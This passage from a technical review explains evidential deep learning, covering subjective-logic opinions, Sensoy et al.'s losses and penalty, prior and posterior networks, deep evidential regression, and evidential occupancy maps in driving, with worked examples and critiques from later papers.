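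Suppose the evidence for three classes is (8, 1, 0). The Dirichlet parameters are (9, 2, 1) and S is 12. The belief masses are 0.667, 0.083 and 0, the uncertainty mass u is 0.25, and the predicted probabilities are 0.75, 0.167 and 0.083.

These are Jøsang's formulas with a prior weight of W = K and a base rate of 1/K for every class, so each α_k is the evidence plus one. The uniform base rate is a default of subjective logic. Jøsang normally sets W to 2, although *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) calls W = K a default too. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) points out that subjective logic does not require W = K.

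The choice of W affects how one should read u. Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example in which 40 units of evidence produce a belief mass of 0.8 on one class and an uncertainty mass of 0.2. With W = 2, the same evidence would give a belief mass of 0.95 and an uncertainty mass of 0.05. With W set to the number of classes, getting u down to 0.5 takes ten units of evidence for ten classes, but 1,000 units for 1,000 classes. Changing W in a trained network would not change the ranking of images by u, but it would change which images fall below a fixed threshold for abstention.

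The uniform base rate matters most when some classes are rare. If a two-class network finds no evidence for or against a rare infection, it gives the infection a probability of 50%, whereas Jøsang would use the infection's frequency in the population.

### Three candidate losses

Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the output is from the known label. The usual losses compare the label with one probability vector, but this network outputs a distribution over such vectors, so Sensoy and colleagues considered three ways to average over that distribution. In the table, j is the correct class, y_k is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and the last column gives the loss for the evidence (8, 1, 0) when class 1 is correct.

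| Loss | What it averages over the Dirichlet distribution | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log marginal likelihood | the probability of the correct class, before taking the logarithm | log S − log α_j | 0.288 |
| Expected cross-entropy | minus the logarithm of that probability | ψ(S) − ψ(α_j) | 0.302 |
| Expected squared error | the squared distance between the label and the probability vector | Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)] | 0.128 |

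The digamma function, ψ, is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The difference between its values at two positive whole numbers is a sum of fractions. Here ψ(12) − ψ(9) is 1/9 + 1/10 + 1/11.

The negative log marginal likelihood equals −log p_j, the ordinary cross-entropy of the mean prediction. Multiplying every α_k by ten leaves it unchanged, so this loss alone does not distinguish a concentrated distribution from a spread-out one with the same mean.

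Sensoy and colleagues chose the expected squared error because it worked better in their experiments. The other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results, and they left the explanation to future work. The code that accompanies the paper, *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, gives an idea of the difference. After 50 passes through the training digits, the average total evidence for test digits was:

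| Loss | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 56 | 2.6 | 98.8% |
| Expected cross-entropy | 14,965 | 4.8 | 98.5% |
| Negative log marginal likelihood | 20,124 | 4.9 | 98.8% |

The loss is not the only cause of the differences in evidence, because the code for the last two rows also replaces ReLU with an exponential function, which grows much faster, and cuts the penalty on large weights to a fifth. Still, three networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ in evidence by a factor of more than 300.

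### Error and variance

The expected squared error is the sum of an error term, Σ(y_k − p_k)², which measures how far the mean prediction is from the label, and a variance term, Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1), which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. For the evidence (8, 1, 0), the error term is 0.25² + 0.167² + 0.083² = 0.097 and the variance term is 0.031.

Sensoy and colleagues prove three propositions about these parts:

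- For every class, the variance term is smaller than the error term.
- Adding evidence for the correct class lowers the error, and removing it raises the error.
- Removing evidence from the wrong class that has the most lowers the error.

In the example, adding one unit of evidence for class 1 would lower the error from 0.097 to 0.083. Removing the single unit for class 2 instead would lower it to 0.050.

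"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" concludes from its propositions that the loss prioritizes fitting the labels over reducing the variance, and that it tends to reduce the variance by adding evidence only when this also improves the fit. The second claim is too strong. Multiplying the parameters (9, 2, 1) by ten leaves the probabilities and the error unchanged but reduces the variance from 0.031 to 0.003, so the loss falls although the prediction is no better. The total evidence rises from 9 to 117, and u falls from 0.25 to 0.025.

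Chen and colleagues similarly object that the variance term pushes the evidence for the correct class towards infinity throughout training, which they expect to worsen overconfidence. Dropping the term would not limit the evidence, though, because extra evidence for the correct class always lowers the error too. Theorists later studied what level of evidence minimises such losses and whether that level is meaningful.

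### The penalty on misleading evidence

Training on the squared error alone can leave evidence on the wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that treats a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. If a few sixes contain the same circle, reducing this evidence may raise the loss on the zeros by more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the misleading evidence remains. Sensoy and colleagues would prefer the total evidence to shrink to zero for an image that the network can't classify correctly.

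They therefore add a penalty. For each training image, they set the correct class's parameter to 1, which removes its evidence, and leave the other parameters as they are. The penalty is the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the flat one. With α̃_k for the altered parameters and S̃ for their sum, it is

KL = log[Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Π_k Γ(α̃_k))] + Σ_k (α̃_k − 1)[ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n − 1)! for a whole number n.

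In the example, (9, 2, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1), so S̃ is 4. The first term is log(6/2) = 1.099 and the second is ψ(2) − ψ(4) = −0.833, so the penalty is 0.265. That is about twice the error and variance combined, even though the network classifies the image correctly and only one of the nine units of evidence is misleading. Removing this unit would lower the total loss from 0.393 to 0.076.

If the penalty applied at full strength from the start, it could push the evidence for difficult images to zero before the network had learned to classify them. Sensoy and colleagues therefore multiply it by min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the current pass through the training data. In the third pass, for example, the penalty of 0.265 would be reduced to 0.080.

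Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty goes beyond its stated purpose. It applies to every training image, not only the misclassified ones, and it is lowest when none of the wrong classes has any evidence. But a badly written 3 may look like an 8, and then some evidence for 8 is appropriate. They measured the penalty's effect on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used six other datasets as unfamiliar inputs.

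| | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence for the correct class | 283 | 1,123 |
| Average evidence for all other classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| Average evidence for unfamiliar images | 29 | 471 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| OOD detection | 82.3% | 84.5% |

The detection score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like the AUROC, is 100% for perfect separation. The penalty cut the evidence for unfamiliar images to a sixteenth, yet detection got slightly worse, because detection depends on how much the evidence for familiar and unfamiliar images overlaps, not on the average amount for each. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty did help on test images with added noise, and they suggest that it limits overfitting by keeping the outputs small.

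### Accuracy and rejected predictions

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method with LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s. They trained one version on the MNIST digits and a larger version on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). They compared the method with a softmax network, dropout, a deep ensemble and three Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight instead of a single value.

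| Method | MNIST accuracy | Accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 76% |
| Dropout | 99.5% | 84% |
| Deep ensemble | 99.3% | 79% |
| Bayesian networks | 99.1–99.3% | 77–84% |
| Evidential network | 99.3% | 83% |

The evidential network's accuracy is close to that of the best methods and, on the photographs, well above plain softmax. Its measured accuracy may be slightly too low, because a prediction with no evidence counts as an error even though the network is in effect abstaining.

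They then rejected every prediction whose u exceeded a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the accuracy of the remaining predictions rose until it reached 100%. An abstaining system needs this behavior, but they plotted accuracy against the threshold rather than the share of images that remained. A reader can't tell how many images the network had to reject to reach 100%, or whether rejecting the same number by softmax confidence would have worked as well.

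### Letters, unseen classes and altered images

For the main test of unfamiliar inputs, Sensoy and colleagues gave the digit networks images of letters from the notMNIST dataset. They gave the photograph networks images from the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training: airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer. Every prediction on these images is wrong, so a good method should be highly uncertain about all of them.

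They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For each method, they plotted the share of images whose entropy was below each possible value. The evidential network's curve stayed lowest in both tests, so it gave high entropy to more images than any other method did.

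The curves include only unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would look perfect on them. They have to be read together with the results for rejected predictions. An AUROC would have combined the two by comparing unfamiliar images with familiar ones, but the paper doesn't report one. The test images were also small (28 or 32 pixels across) and came from only two pairs of datasets.

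A third test rotated a handwritten 1 in steps up to 180 degrees. The softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with high probability. The evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees, and its u rose.

Finally, Sensoy and colleagues altered the test images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. They left out the deep ensemble because its training had already included such images. On the digits, dropout kept the highest accuracy but was confident even when it was wrong. The evidential network was less accurate, but its wrong predictions had high entropy, as they did on the photographs. These attacks were designed to change the predicted class. In later robustness tests, researchers also tried attacking the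 uncertainty itself.

### Entropy and the uncertainty mass

Sensoy and colleagues used entropy because the competing methods have no uncertainty mass, and a common measure made the comparison fair. But entropy depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, so it is the same for (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20), although u is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The comparisons therefore show that the new training method gives better probabilities for unfamiliar images, but not that the Dirichlet strength adds anything to them.

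Chen and colleagues later tested the original method by ranking images once by u and once by the highest predicted probability. The average detection scores from the two rankings differed by no more than 0.02 percentage points on each of the six unfamiliar datasets.

The penalty probably explains this. When nearly all the evidence is for one class, the highest probability is (e + 1)/(e + K), which equals 1 − u(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, this is 1 − 0.9u, so the two measures rank images identically. An opinion about ten classes can in principle distinguish ignorance from conflict, but a network trained to output evidence for only one class at a time loses most of that ability.

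### What the network takes from subjective logic

The network uses the opinion, its translation into a Dirichlet distribution, and the projected probability. It doesn't need fusion, discounting or deduction, because there is only one source and one question. It also can't assign belief to a set of classes, such as "cat or dog".

A reviewer of the paper by Sensoy and colleagues asked why it needed the theory of evidence, since one can also use a Dirichlet distribution in an ordinary Bayesian setting. The question is fair because all three losses are standard averages over a Dirichlet distribution, and only the names and the formula for u come from subjective logic.

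Chen and colleagues defend one idea borrowed from subjective logic, the projected probability. They kept ordinary losses and only replaced the softmax probability with the projected probability, which improved OOD detection by more than 4%. The projected probability adds a constant to each class's evidence before dividing by the total, so it retains some information about the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. With a constant of 1, evidence of (8, 1, 0) gives the top class 75%, while (80, 10, 0) gives it 87%. This is an advantage, but adding the constant doesn't require subjective logic's concept of opinions.

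The network distinguishes less well between missing and conflicting evidence. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* includes an image with a 0 and a 6 side by side, each easy to recognise. The softmax network classifies it as a 2, with a probability of 78%. The evidential network trained on squared error finds no evidence for any digit and outputs u = 1. This answer is much better, and it is defensible because no training image contains two digits, but a person would see strong evidence for both 0 and 6. In the terms of Jøsang and colleagues, the opinion should have high dissonance and low vacuity, but the network's opinion has low dissonance and high vacuity.

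### Learned evidence and counted evidence

For Jøsang, r and s are numbers of observations, which anyone can check. Sensoy and colleagues define evidence more loosely, as the amount of support collected from data for assigning an image to a class. Gao and colleagues nevertheless say that one can interpret e_k as a number of observations, and suggest that "observation" might be a better word than "evidence".

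The training records in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* don't fit this interpretation of evidence as a count of observations. With the expected cross-entropy, the average evidence for correctly classified test digits was 43 after one pass through the training data, 766 after ten, 4,265 after twenty and 14,965 after fifty. The training images were the same throughout, so a count of observations would not have grown. With the squared error, the evidence grew much less but still nearly doubled, from 30 to 56.

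The scale of the evidence therefore depends on the loss, the last layer, the penalties and the length of training. The evidence may still be useful, because detecting unfamiliar images requires only that they receive less of it than familiar ones. In the same records, misclassified digits had far less evidence than correctly classified ones under all three losses. But a reader can't treat 40 units from a network as equivalent to 40 observations in a reputation system. Adding the outputs of two networks by cumulative fusion would be questionable for the same reason, and because networks trained on the same images are not independent sources.

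The loss also does not specify how much evidence an unfamiliar image should receive, because it is a sum over training images only. Sensoy and colleagues never showed their network a letter during training, so if letters get little evidence, that is a by-product of how the network generalises from digits. ReLU makes an output of exactly zero easy to reach, but the network cannot learn from images for which all its outputs are zero, and Gao and colleagues report that most later work uses smoother functions. They also report that the original method can remain highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, which led several groups to include real or artificial examples of such inputs in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) extended the original method with generative models.

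## Prior networks, posterior networks and evidential regression (2018–2023)

The loss in Sensoy et al. (2018) does not specify how much evidence an unfamiliar image should receive. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) made this part of the training. A prior network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but it is trained to make that distribution sharp for ordinary labelled examples and flat for out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, which stand in for all unfamiliar inputs.

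### Sharp and flat targets

The network computes a logit z_k for each class and sets α_k = exp(z_k), so the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is the softmax output. The standard cross-entropy loss depends only on this mean and leaves the Dirichlet strength S undetermined, so Malinin and Gales fix S by choosing target parameters. For an OOD example, every target parameter is 1. For a labelled CIFAR-10 photograph, the target parameters add up to 100, and the correct class gets nearly all of that total. The loss is the KL divergence between the target distribution and the network's output, summed over both kinds of example.

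To separate the kinds of uncertainty, Malinin and Gales start from the entropy of the mean probabilities, which they call total uncertainty. They then calculate the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the probability vectors that the Dirichlet distribution describes:

−Σ_k μ_k [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(S + 1)]

The difference between the two is the mutual information between the label and the probability vector. It measures how much one expects to learn about the probabilities from seeing a single label. The values below are for three classes and use natural logarithms.

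| Situation | Parameters | Total uncertainty | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear example of class 1 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.008 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | (20, 20, 20) | 1.099 | 1.082 | 0.016 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

The ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs have the same total uncertainty, but the mutual information is 16 times as high for the unfamiliar one. But three quarters of the unfamiliar input's uncertainty is still expected entropy, because most probability vectors in a flat distribution spread substantial probability across more than one class. High expected entropy therefore doesn't prove that the outcome is random.

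In the experiments, a CIFAR-10 prior network used CIFAR-100 photographs as its OOD examples. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 98.5%, compared with 90.8% for the entropy of an ordinary classifier. For TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 94.6% and 88.7%. For misclassification detection, the prior network and the classifier had almost the same AUROC, at 92.2% and 92.4%, but the prior network had a larger area under the precision–recall curve, at 52.7% compared with 48.7%.

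The entropy of the prior network's mean probabilities did almost as well as measures of the distribution's spread, with 98.2% for house numbers, so most of the gain came from training on OOD examples rather than from the second-order distribution. Malinin and Gales attribute the small difference to the clearly distinct classes in these datasets, so they added heavy noise to the MNIST digits in both training and testing, and tested how well the network could distinguish them from handwritten characters in other alphabets. The AUROC of the prior network's mutual information fell to 22%, far below random guessing. Differential entropy, another measure of spread that is highest for a flat distribution, still reached 99.8%.

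### Forward and reverse KL

A year later, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) identified a fault in the original loss that probably explains the 22%. The original loss uses the forward KL divergence, which averages log(target/output) over the target distribution, so the output must put some probability wherever the target does. The loss works when each input clearly belongs to one class, but not when classes overlap.

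Suppose images with a certain appearance belong equally often to class 1 and class 2. The 2019 targets set the parameter for the correct class to β + 1, where β is chosen by hand, and all the others to 1. If β is 100, half of these images have the target Beta(101, 1) and half have Beta(1, 101). The average target has one peak near a probability of 0 and another near 1, and a single Beta distribution must be U-shaped to cover both. The best fit under forward KL is about Beta(0.21, 0.21).

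Reverse KL instead averages log(output/target) over the output distribution. The best fit is then the Dirichlet whose parameters are the averages of the target parameters, here Beta(51, 51).

| Output | Mean | S | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Beta(0.21, 0.21) | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Reverse KL, Beta(51, 51) | 0.5 | 102 | 0.005 |
| Target for OOD examples, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.19 |

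With forward KL training, a familiar but ambiguous image has more mutual information than an unfamiliar one. Malinin and Gales observed this in a simulation with three overlapping classes, where mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. Training with reverse KL corrected this. Differential entropy avoids the problem in the two-class example, since it is −1.9 for Beta(0.21, 0.21) and 0 for the flat distribution.

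Reverse KL also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.7% with forward KL alone and 7.5% with reverse KL, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary classifier and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. The 2018 network had reached 8.5% with an additional cross-entropy loss, which reverse KL made unnecessary.

On familiar inputs, however, the reverse KL loss pushes S towards β + K whether the training set has a thousand images or a million, so S is still not a count.

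### Dependence on the chosen OOD examples

The choice of OOD training examples strongly affects detection. Malinin and Gales trained a CIFAR-100 network with TinyImageNet as the OOD data. Its AUROC was 100% for detecting LSUN, a set of scene photographs, but only 57.8% for CIFAR-10, where an ensemble reached 76.5%. They attributed the poor CIFAR-10 result partly to the classifier and partly to the OOD examples, and called for research into how to choose them.

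The OOD examples can also be deliberately altered images. Malinin and Gales trained networks to classify such images correctly but with a wide Dirichlet distribution. They then attacked the networks with alterations designed to swap the two most likely classes without changing the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the rate of attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection was 0.25, even after 1,000 steps of optimisation. For the other defences it reached 0.5, the maximum on this measure.

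In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) objected to training prior networks on OOD examples at all. Developers often have no suitable examples, and no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. Nothing limits the evidence that a prior network assigns to unfamiliar inputs missing from that set, so its total evidence over all possible inputs can far exceed the number of training examples.

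### Posterior networks

Their posterior network derives its evidence from a model of where the training data lie. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network without its final layer, first reduces an image to a short list of features, z. For each class c, a second component learns a probability density P(z | c) over these features. With N_c training examples in class c, the Dirichlet parameters are

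α_c = 1 + N_c · P(z | c)

Suppose two classes have 1,000 training images each. If their densities at an input are 0.05 and 0.001, the pseudo-counts are 50 and 1, and the uncertainty mass u is 0.04. If both densities are one millionth, each pseudo-count is 0.001 and u is almost 1.

A density must integrate to one, so the pseudo-counts for class c integrate to N_c over the feature space. Raising the evidence near the training examples therefore lowers it elsewhere, so the network can be trained without OOD examples. Charpentier and colleagues model the densities with normalizing flows, which reshape a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through reversible steps that keep the total probability at one. The simplest version added only 80 parameters per class.

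The encoder and densities train together on the loss

−[ψ(α_j) − ψ(S)] − λ·H(α)

where j is the correct class and H(α) is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. The first part is the expected cross-entropy that Sensoy and colleagues considered, and it rewards evidence for the correct class. The entropy term favours flatter distributions, but Charpentier and colleagues give it a weight λ of only 0.00001. Up to a constant factor, this is the loss that reverse KL applies to familiar examples with β = 100,000, and *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) later criticised both methods together. What distinguishes a posterior network is the limit that the density places on its evidence.

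Charpentier and colleagues compared digit classifiers on Japanese characters, pictures of clothing, and the same Japanese characters with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. They scored how well each classifier's total evidence separated digits from the other images, using the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Model | OOD examples in training | Japanese characters | Clothing | Unscaled characters |
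|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | random noise | 53.8% | 72.2% | 8.9% |
| Prior network | clothing | 78.1% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Posterior network | none | 94.6% | 97.2% | 100% |

The prior networks usually assigned more evidence to the unscaled characters than to real digits. When two of the 11 classes in a table of motor measurements were left out of training, the posterior network scored 88.7%, compared with 50.6% for an ensemble. Without the density model, its score fell to 31.2%, although its accuracy also fell from 98% to 55%.

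The results for photographs are less convincing. The posterior network scored 77.7% for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, compared with 49.4% for the prior network. But that prior network used random noise as its OOD training examples and classified only 65% of the photographs correctly, whereas Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 for this and their prior network had an accuracy of 92.5%. The posterior network's top class probability was also a better detector than its total evidence, with a score of 80.2%, and it was better for all four encoders that Charpentier and colleagues tried on this task.

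### Counts, times and other outputs

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, extended the method beyond classification. Their network uses a single density for all classes, which gives the total evidence n, and a separate output χ, which describes the prediction. It combines them with a default prediction χ₀ that is worth n₀ observations:

χ_post = (n₀·χ₀ + n·χ) / (n₀ + n)

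For classification, χ is a vector of class probabilities, χ₀ gives every class 1/K, and n₀ is K. The result is the projected probability of an opinion with prior weight K and equal base rates, so the predicted probabilities are close to the base rates when there is little evidence. For a continuous quantity, χ contains the mean and the mean square of a normal distribution. For counts, such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour, χ is the mean of a Poisson distribution.

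Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence tends to zero as almost any input is scaled up, under mild conditions on the encoder and the density. Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU classifiers become nearly certain under the same scaling. But the theorem on evidence does not cover an unfamiliar photograph with ordinary pixel values.

Detecting such a photograph depends on the features. An encoder trained to recognise shapes may discard colour, in which case the density will not reflect an object's unusual colour. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their definition of OOD as specific to the task. The limit on total evidence does not help because it applies to the feature space, and any number of unfamiliar images can map to the same well-supported features.

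The pseudo-counts also depend on the scale of the features. If every coordinate of a six-dimensional feature space were halved, all the densities and pseudo-counts would rise by a factor of 64, even though the training data had not changed. Charpentier and colleagues also adjust the evidence budget to the number of dimensions because this works better in practice. The formula starts from a number of observations, but its result is not a number of observations in Jøsang's sense.

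The type of output distribution also affects the results. Charpentier and colleagues trained the network on one season of the bicycle data and tested whether it could recognise the others. The detection score for winter was 55% with a normal distribution and 85% with a Poisson distribution. However, the Poisson version had a higher calibration error, 31.0 compared with 1.95.

Charpentier and colleagues also combined several natural posterior networks by cumulative fusion, which assumes independent sources, although networks trained on the same data are not independent. The combination improved accuracy and detection on photographs, but on one regression dataset it raised the calibration error from 2.0 to 5.5. Counting the same evidence several times could explain this increase, but they did not test that explanation.

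### Deep evidential regression

Regression means predicting a continuous quantity, such as the distance to an object in a photograph. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extended prior networks to such tasks, partly by training one network to imitate an ensemble. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) instead adapted the approach of Sensoy and colleagues. Their method needed neither an ensemble nor OOD examples.

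They assume that the target y has a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The counterpart of the Dirichlet distribution is then the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about both μ and σ². The network outputs its four parameters: γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, and ν is the number of pseudo-observations behind it. The other two parameters describe σ². Amini and colleagues calculate the uncertainties as

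aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1), epistemic variance = β / [ν(α − 1)]

For example, the output (10, 4, 3, 8) predicts 10, with an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1.

Averaging over all possible values of μ and σ² gives a Student t-distribution for y, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. It has centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared width β(1 + ν)/(να). The loss is

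−log p(y | γ, ν, α, β) + λ·|y − γ|·(2ν + α)

The first term rewards a t-distribution that fits the observed value. The second penalises evidence in proportion to the prediction error, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Amini and colleagues could not use a KL penalty like the one Sensoy and colleagues used, because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with no evidence is undefined.

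On nine small datasets, the method's log-likelihoods were as good as or better than those of dropout and an ensemble of five networks. It made a prediction in about 1 millisecond, while the other two took more than 3. When predicting depth from photographs of rooms, it had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty was also higher on outdoor driving scenes than on rooms.

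Charpentier and colleagues later obtained weaker results with the method on the same depth task. Its epistemic uncertainty scored 62.7% for detecting a different set of driving scenes, compared with 93.2% for a natural posterior network. The method's depth predictions were slightly more accurate, though, with a typical error of 28.9 cm against 29.7 cm.

### Parameters that the data do not determine

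Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the loss cannot identify all four parameters. The observed values affect training only through the t-distribution, which has a centre, a width and a number of degrees of freedom. Three quantities cannot determine four parameters. In the example above, with γ fixed at 10 and α at 3, all of the following outputs give exactly the same t-distribution:

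| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The data can determine the total variance but not how to divide it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Because the penalty is always lower for a smaller ν, fully minimising the loss would send ν towards zero and label all the variance epistemic, however much data the network had seen.

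Meinert and colleagues then asked why the method works in practice. They repeated one of Amini and colleagues' experiments, in which a network learns y = x³ from 1,000 noisy points between −4 and 4, and averaged the results of 50 runs. Large errors early in training reduce ν quickly, but ν falls more slowly as the fit improves. The final ν therefore depends on how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. The epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training range, as it should be, but its numerical value had no standard statistical meaning. The estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, although the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere.

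The choice of curve may have helped. A network whose predictions start near zero has an error of about 64 at x = 4 but only about 1 at x = 1, so ν probably falls most at the edges of the data, next to the region where it should be low.

Meinert and colleagues suggest using the width of the t-distribution as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. In the cubic experiment, the width was close to the true value of 3. All three outputs in the table have the same width, about 1.8, so the data determine it. But 1/√ν is 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the output, so the epistemic uncertainty remains undetermined.

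They also proposed dividing the prediction error in the penalty by this width, so that regions don't lose evidence merely because they are noisy. They tested a simplified version, with a normal distribution in place of the t-distribution, on a narrow spike with ten times as much noise on one side as on the other. The original method's epistemic uncertainty was lopsided, while the simplified version's was symmetric. But on the cubic curve, the simplified version varied more from run to run. *DeepUQ* (2024) uses a penalty of this kind while keeping the t-distribution.

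In the depth task, the original epistemic uncertainty was nearly identical to the width of the t-distribution, which mainly reflects noise. After long training, an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation also became good at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, though its calibration got worse. Meinert and colleagues concede that they can't repair the underlying problem. They still consider the method a valuable heuristic when a system only needs to decide whether to pass a case to a person, because the exact uncertainty then matters less.

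The four models differ in what they need for training and in the assumption on which their epistemic uncertainty rests:

| Model | Needs for training | Outputs | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | Labelled examples, OOD examples and a chosen target strength | Dirichlet distribution | The OOD examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs it will meet |
| Posterior network | Labelled examples and one density per class | Dirichlet distribution | Unfamiliar inputs have features with low density |
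| Natural posterior network | Labelled examples, one density, a default prediction and a type of output distribution | Distribution over the parameters of the chosen output type | As for posterior networks, and the output type suits the data |
| Deep evidential regression | Inputs with measured values and a penalty strength | Normal-inverse-gamma distribution | Training leaves ν low where knowledge is lacking, although the loss does not ensure this |

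## Evidential networks in driving and medical imaging (2019 to now)

When an uncertainty estimate is high, a car can return control to its driver and a hospital can send the image to a radiologist. In both settings, it also helps to know which part of an image is uncertain. An evidential network can show this by giving each pixel its own uncertainty mass in a single forward pass.

### Maps of free, occupied and unknown space

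Driverless cars often represent their surroundings as a grid seen from above and estimate whether something occupies each cell. An occupancy probability of 0.5 could mean that a truck hides the cell or that the sensors disagree about it. An evidential occupancy map distinguishes these cases by giving each cell separate masses for free, occupied and unknown. Such maps are older than evidential networks. According to *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* (2021), the vehicle Caroline used them in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. The paper also notes that a free cell is not necessarily drivable, so a car still has to find the road.

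A single scan leaves much of the map empty. Wirges, Stiller and Hartenbach (2018), in *Evidential Occupancy Grid Map Augmentation using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict from one scan what a map built from many viewpoints would contain. Radar is cheap and works in most conditions, but its detections are sparse and noisy. Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2019), in *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation*, took a similar approach with radar, using the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues.

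Bauer and colleagues used a car with a radar at each corner. They plotted the detections on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with moving objects in a separate layer. For each cell, the network outputs two numbers. The square of the first is the evidence that the cell is free, and the square of the second is the evidence that it is occupied. Evidence of 6 and 0, for example, gives masses of 0.75 for free, 0 for occupied and 0.25 for unknown. The training targets came from a lidar, a more precise sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They combined its scans over the whole drive, so the targets also covered some areas hidden from the car at the time.

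The usual loss did not work for cells the lidar had never observed. The closest available target was a probability of 0.5 for each class, which the network could match with large, equal amounts of evidence for both. Its output therefore indicated conflicting evidence instead of a lack of evidence. For these cells, Bauer and colleagues replaced the loss with (1 − u)², which is lowest when there is no evidence. This trains the network directly to output high u, but the training examples are hidden areas rather than unfamiliar ones.

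They compared the network with a conventional radar model and with a softmax network that treated "unknown" as a third class. The table shows how each method labelled cells visible to the lidar.

| Method | Free cells: free / occupied / unknown | Occupied cells: free / occupied / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 25% / 0% / 75% | 25% / 4% / 71% |
| Softmax network | 76% / 16% / 8% | 17% / 71% / 12% |
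| Evidential network | 64% / 3% / 33% | 8% / 20% / 72% |

The most dangerous error is to label an occupied cell as free. The evidential network did this half as often as the softmax network, but mainly because it labelled most occupied cells as unknown. When it labelled an occupied cell as either free or occupied, it was wrong 29% of the time (8 out of 28), compared with 19% for the softmax network. Bauer and colleagues did not test whether the softmax network would have made as few of these dangerous errors if it had labelled as many cells as unknown. All the data came from one driven route. Their networks also averaged several dropout samples for each prediction, so they lost the advantage of a single pass.

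Real driving data with reliable labels are hard to obtain. *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2021) describes a lidar network trained in simulation that had some advantages on real data but still needed to generalise better. Kälble, Wirges and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving*, instead used evidence theory to build better training maps from lidar scans. The evidence in their method comes from sensor measurements, and the network only learns from the resulting maps. When they converted the maps back into distances, the average error was 30% to 52% lower than for other training maps on one dataset, and 53% lower on another. An existing camera network trained on the new maps had a 25% lower error.

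### Outlining and detecting objects

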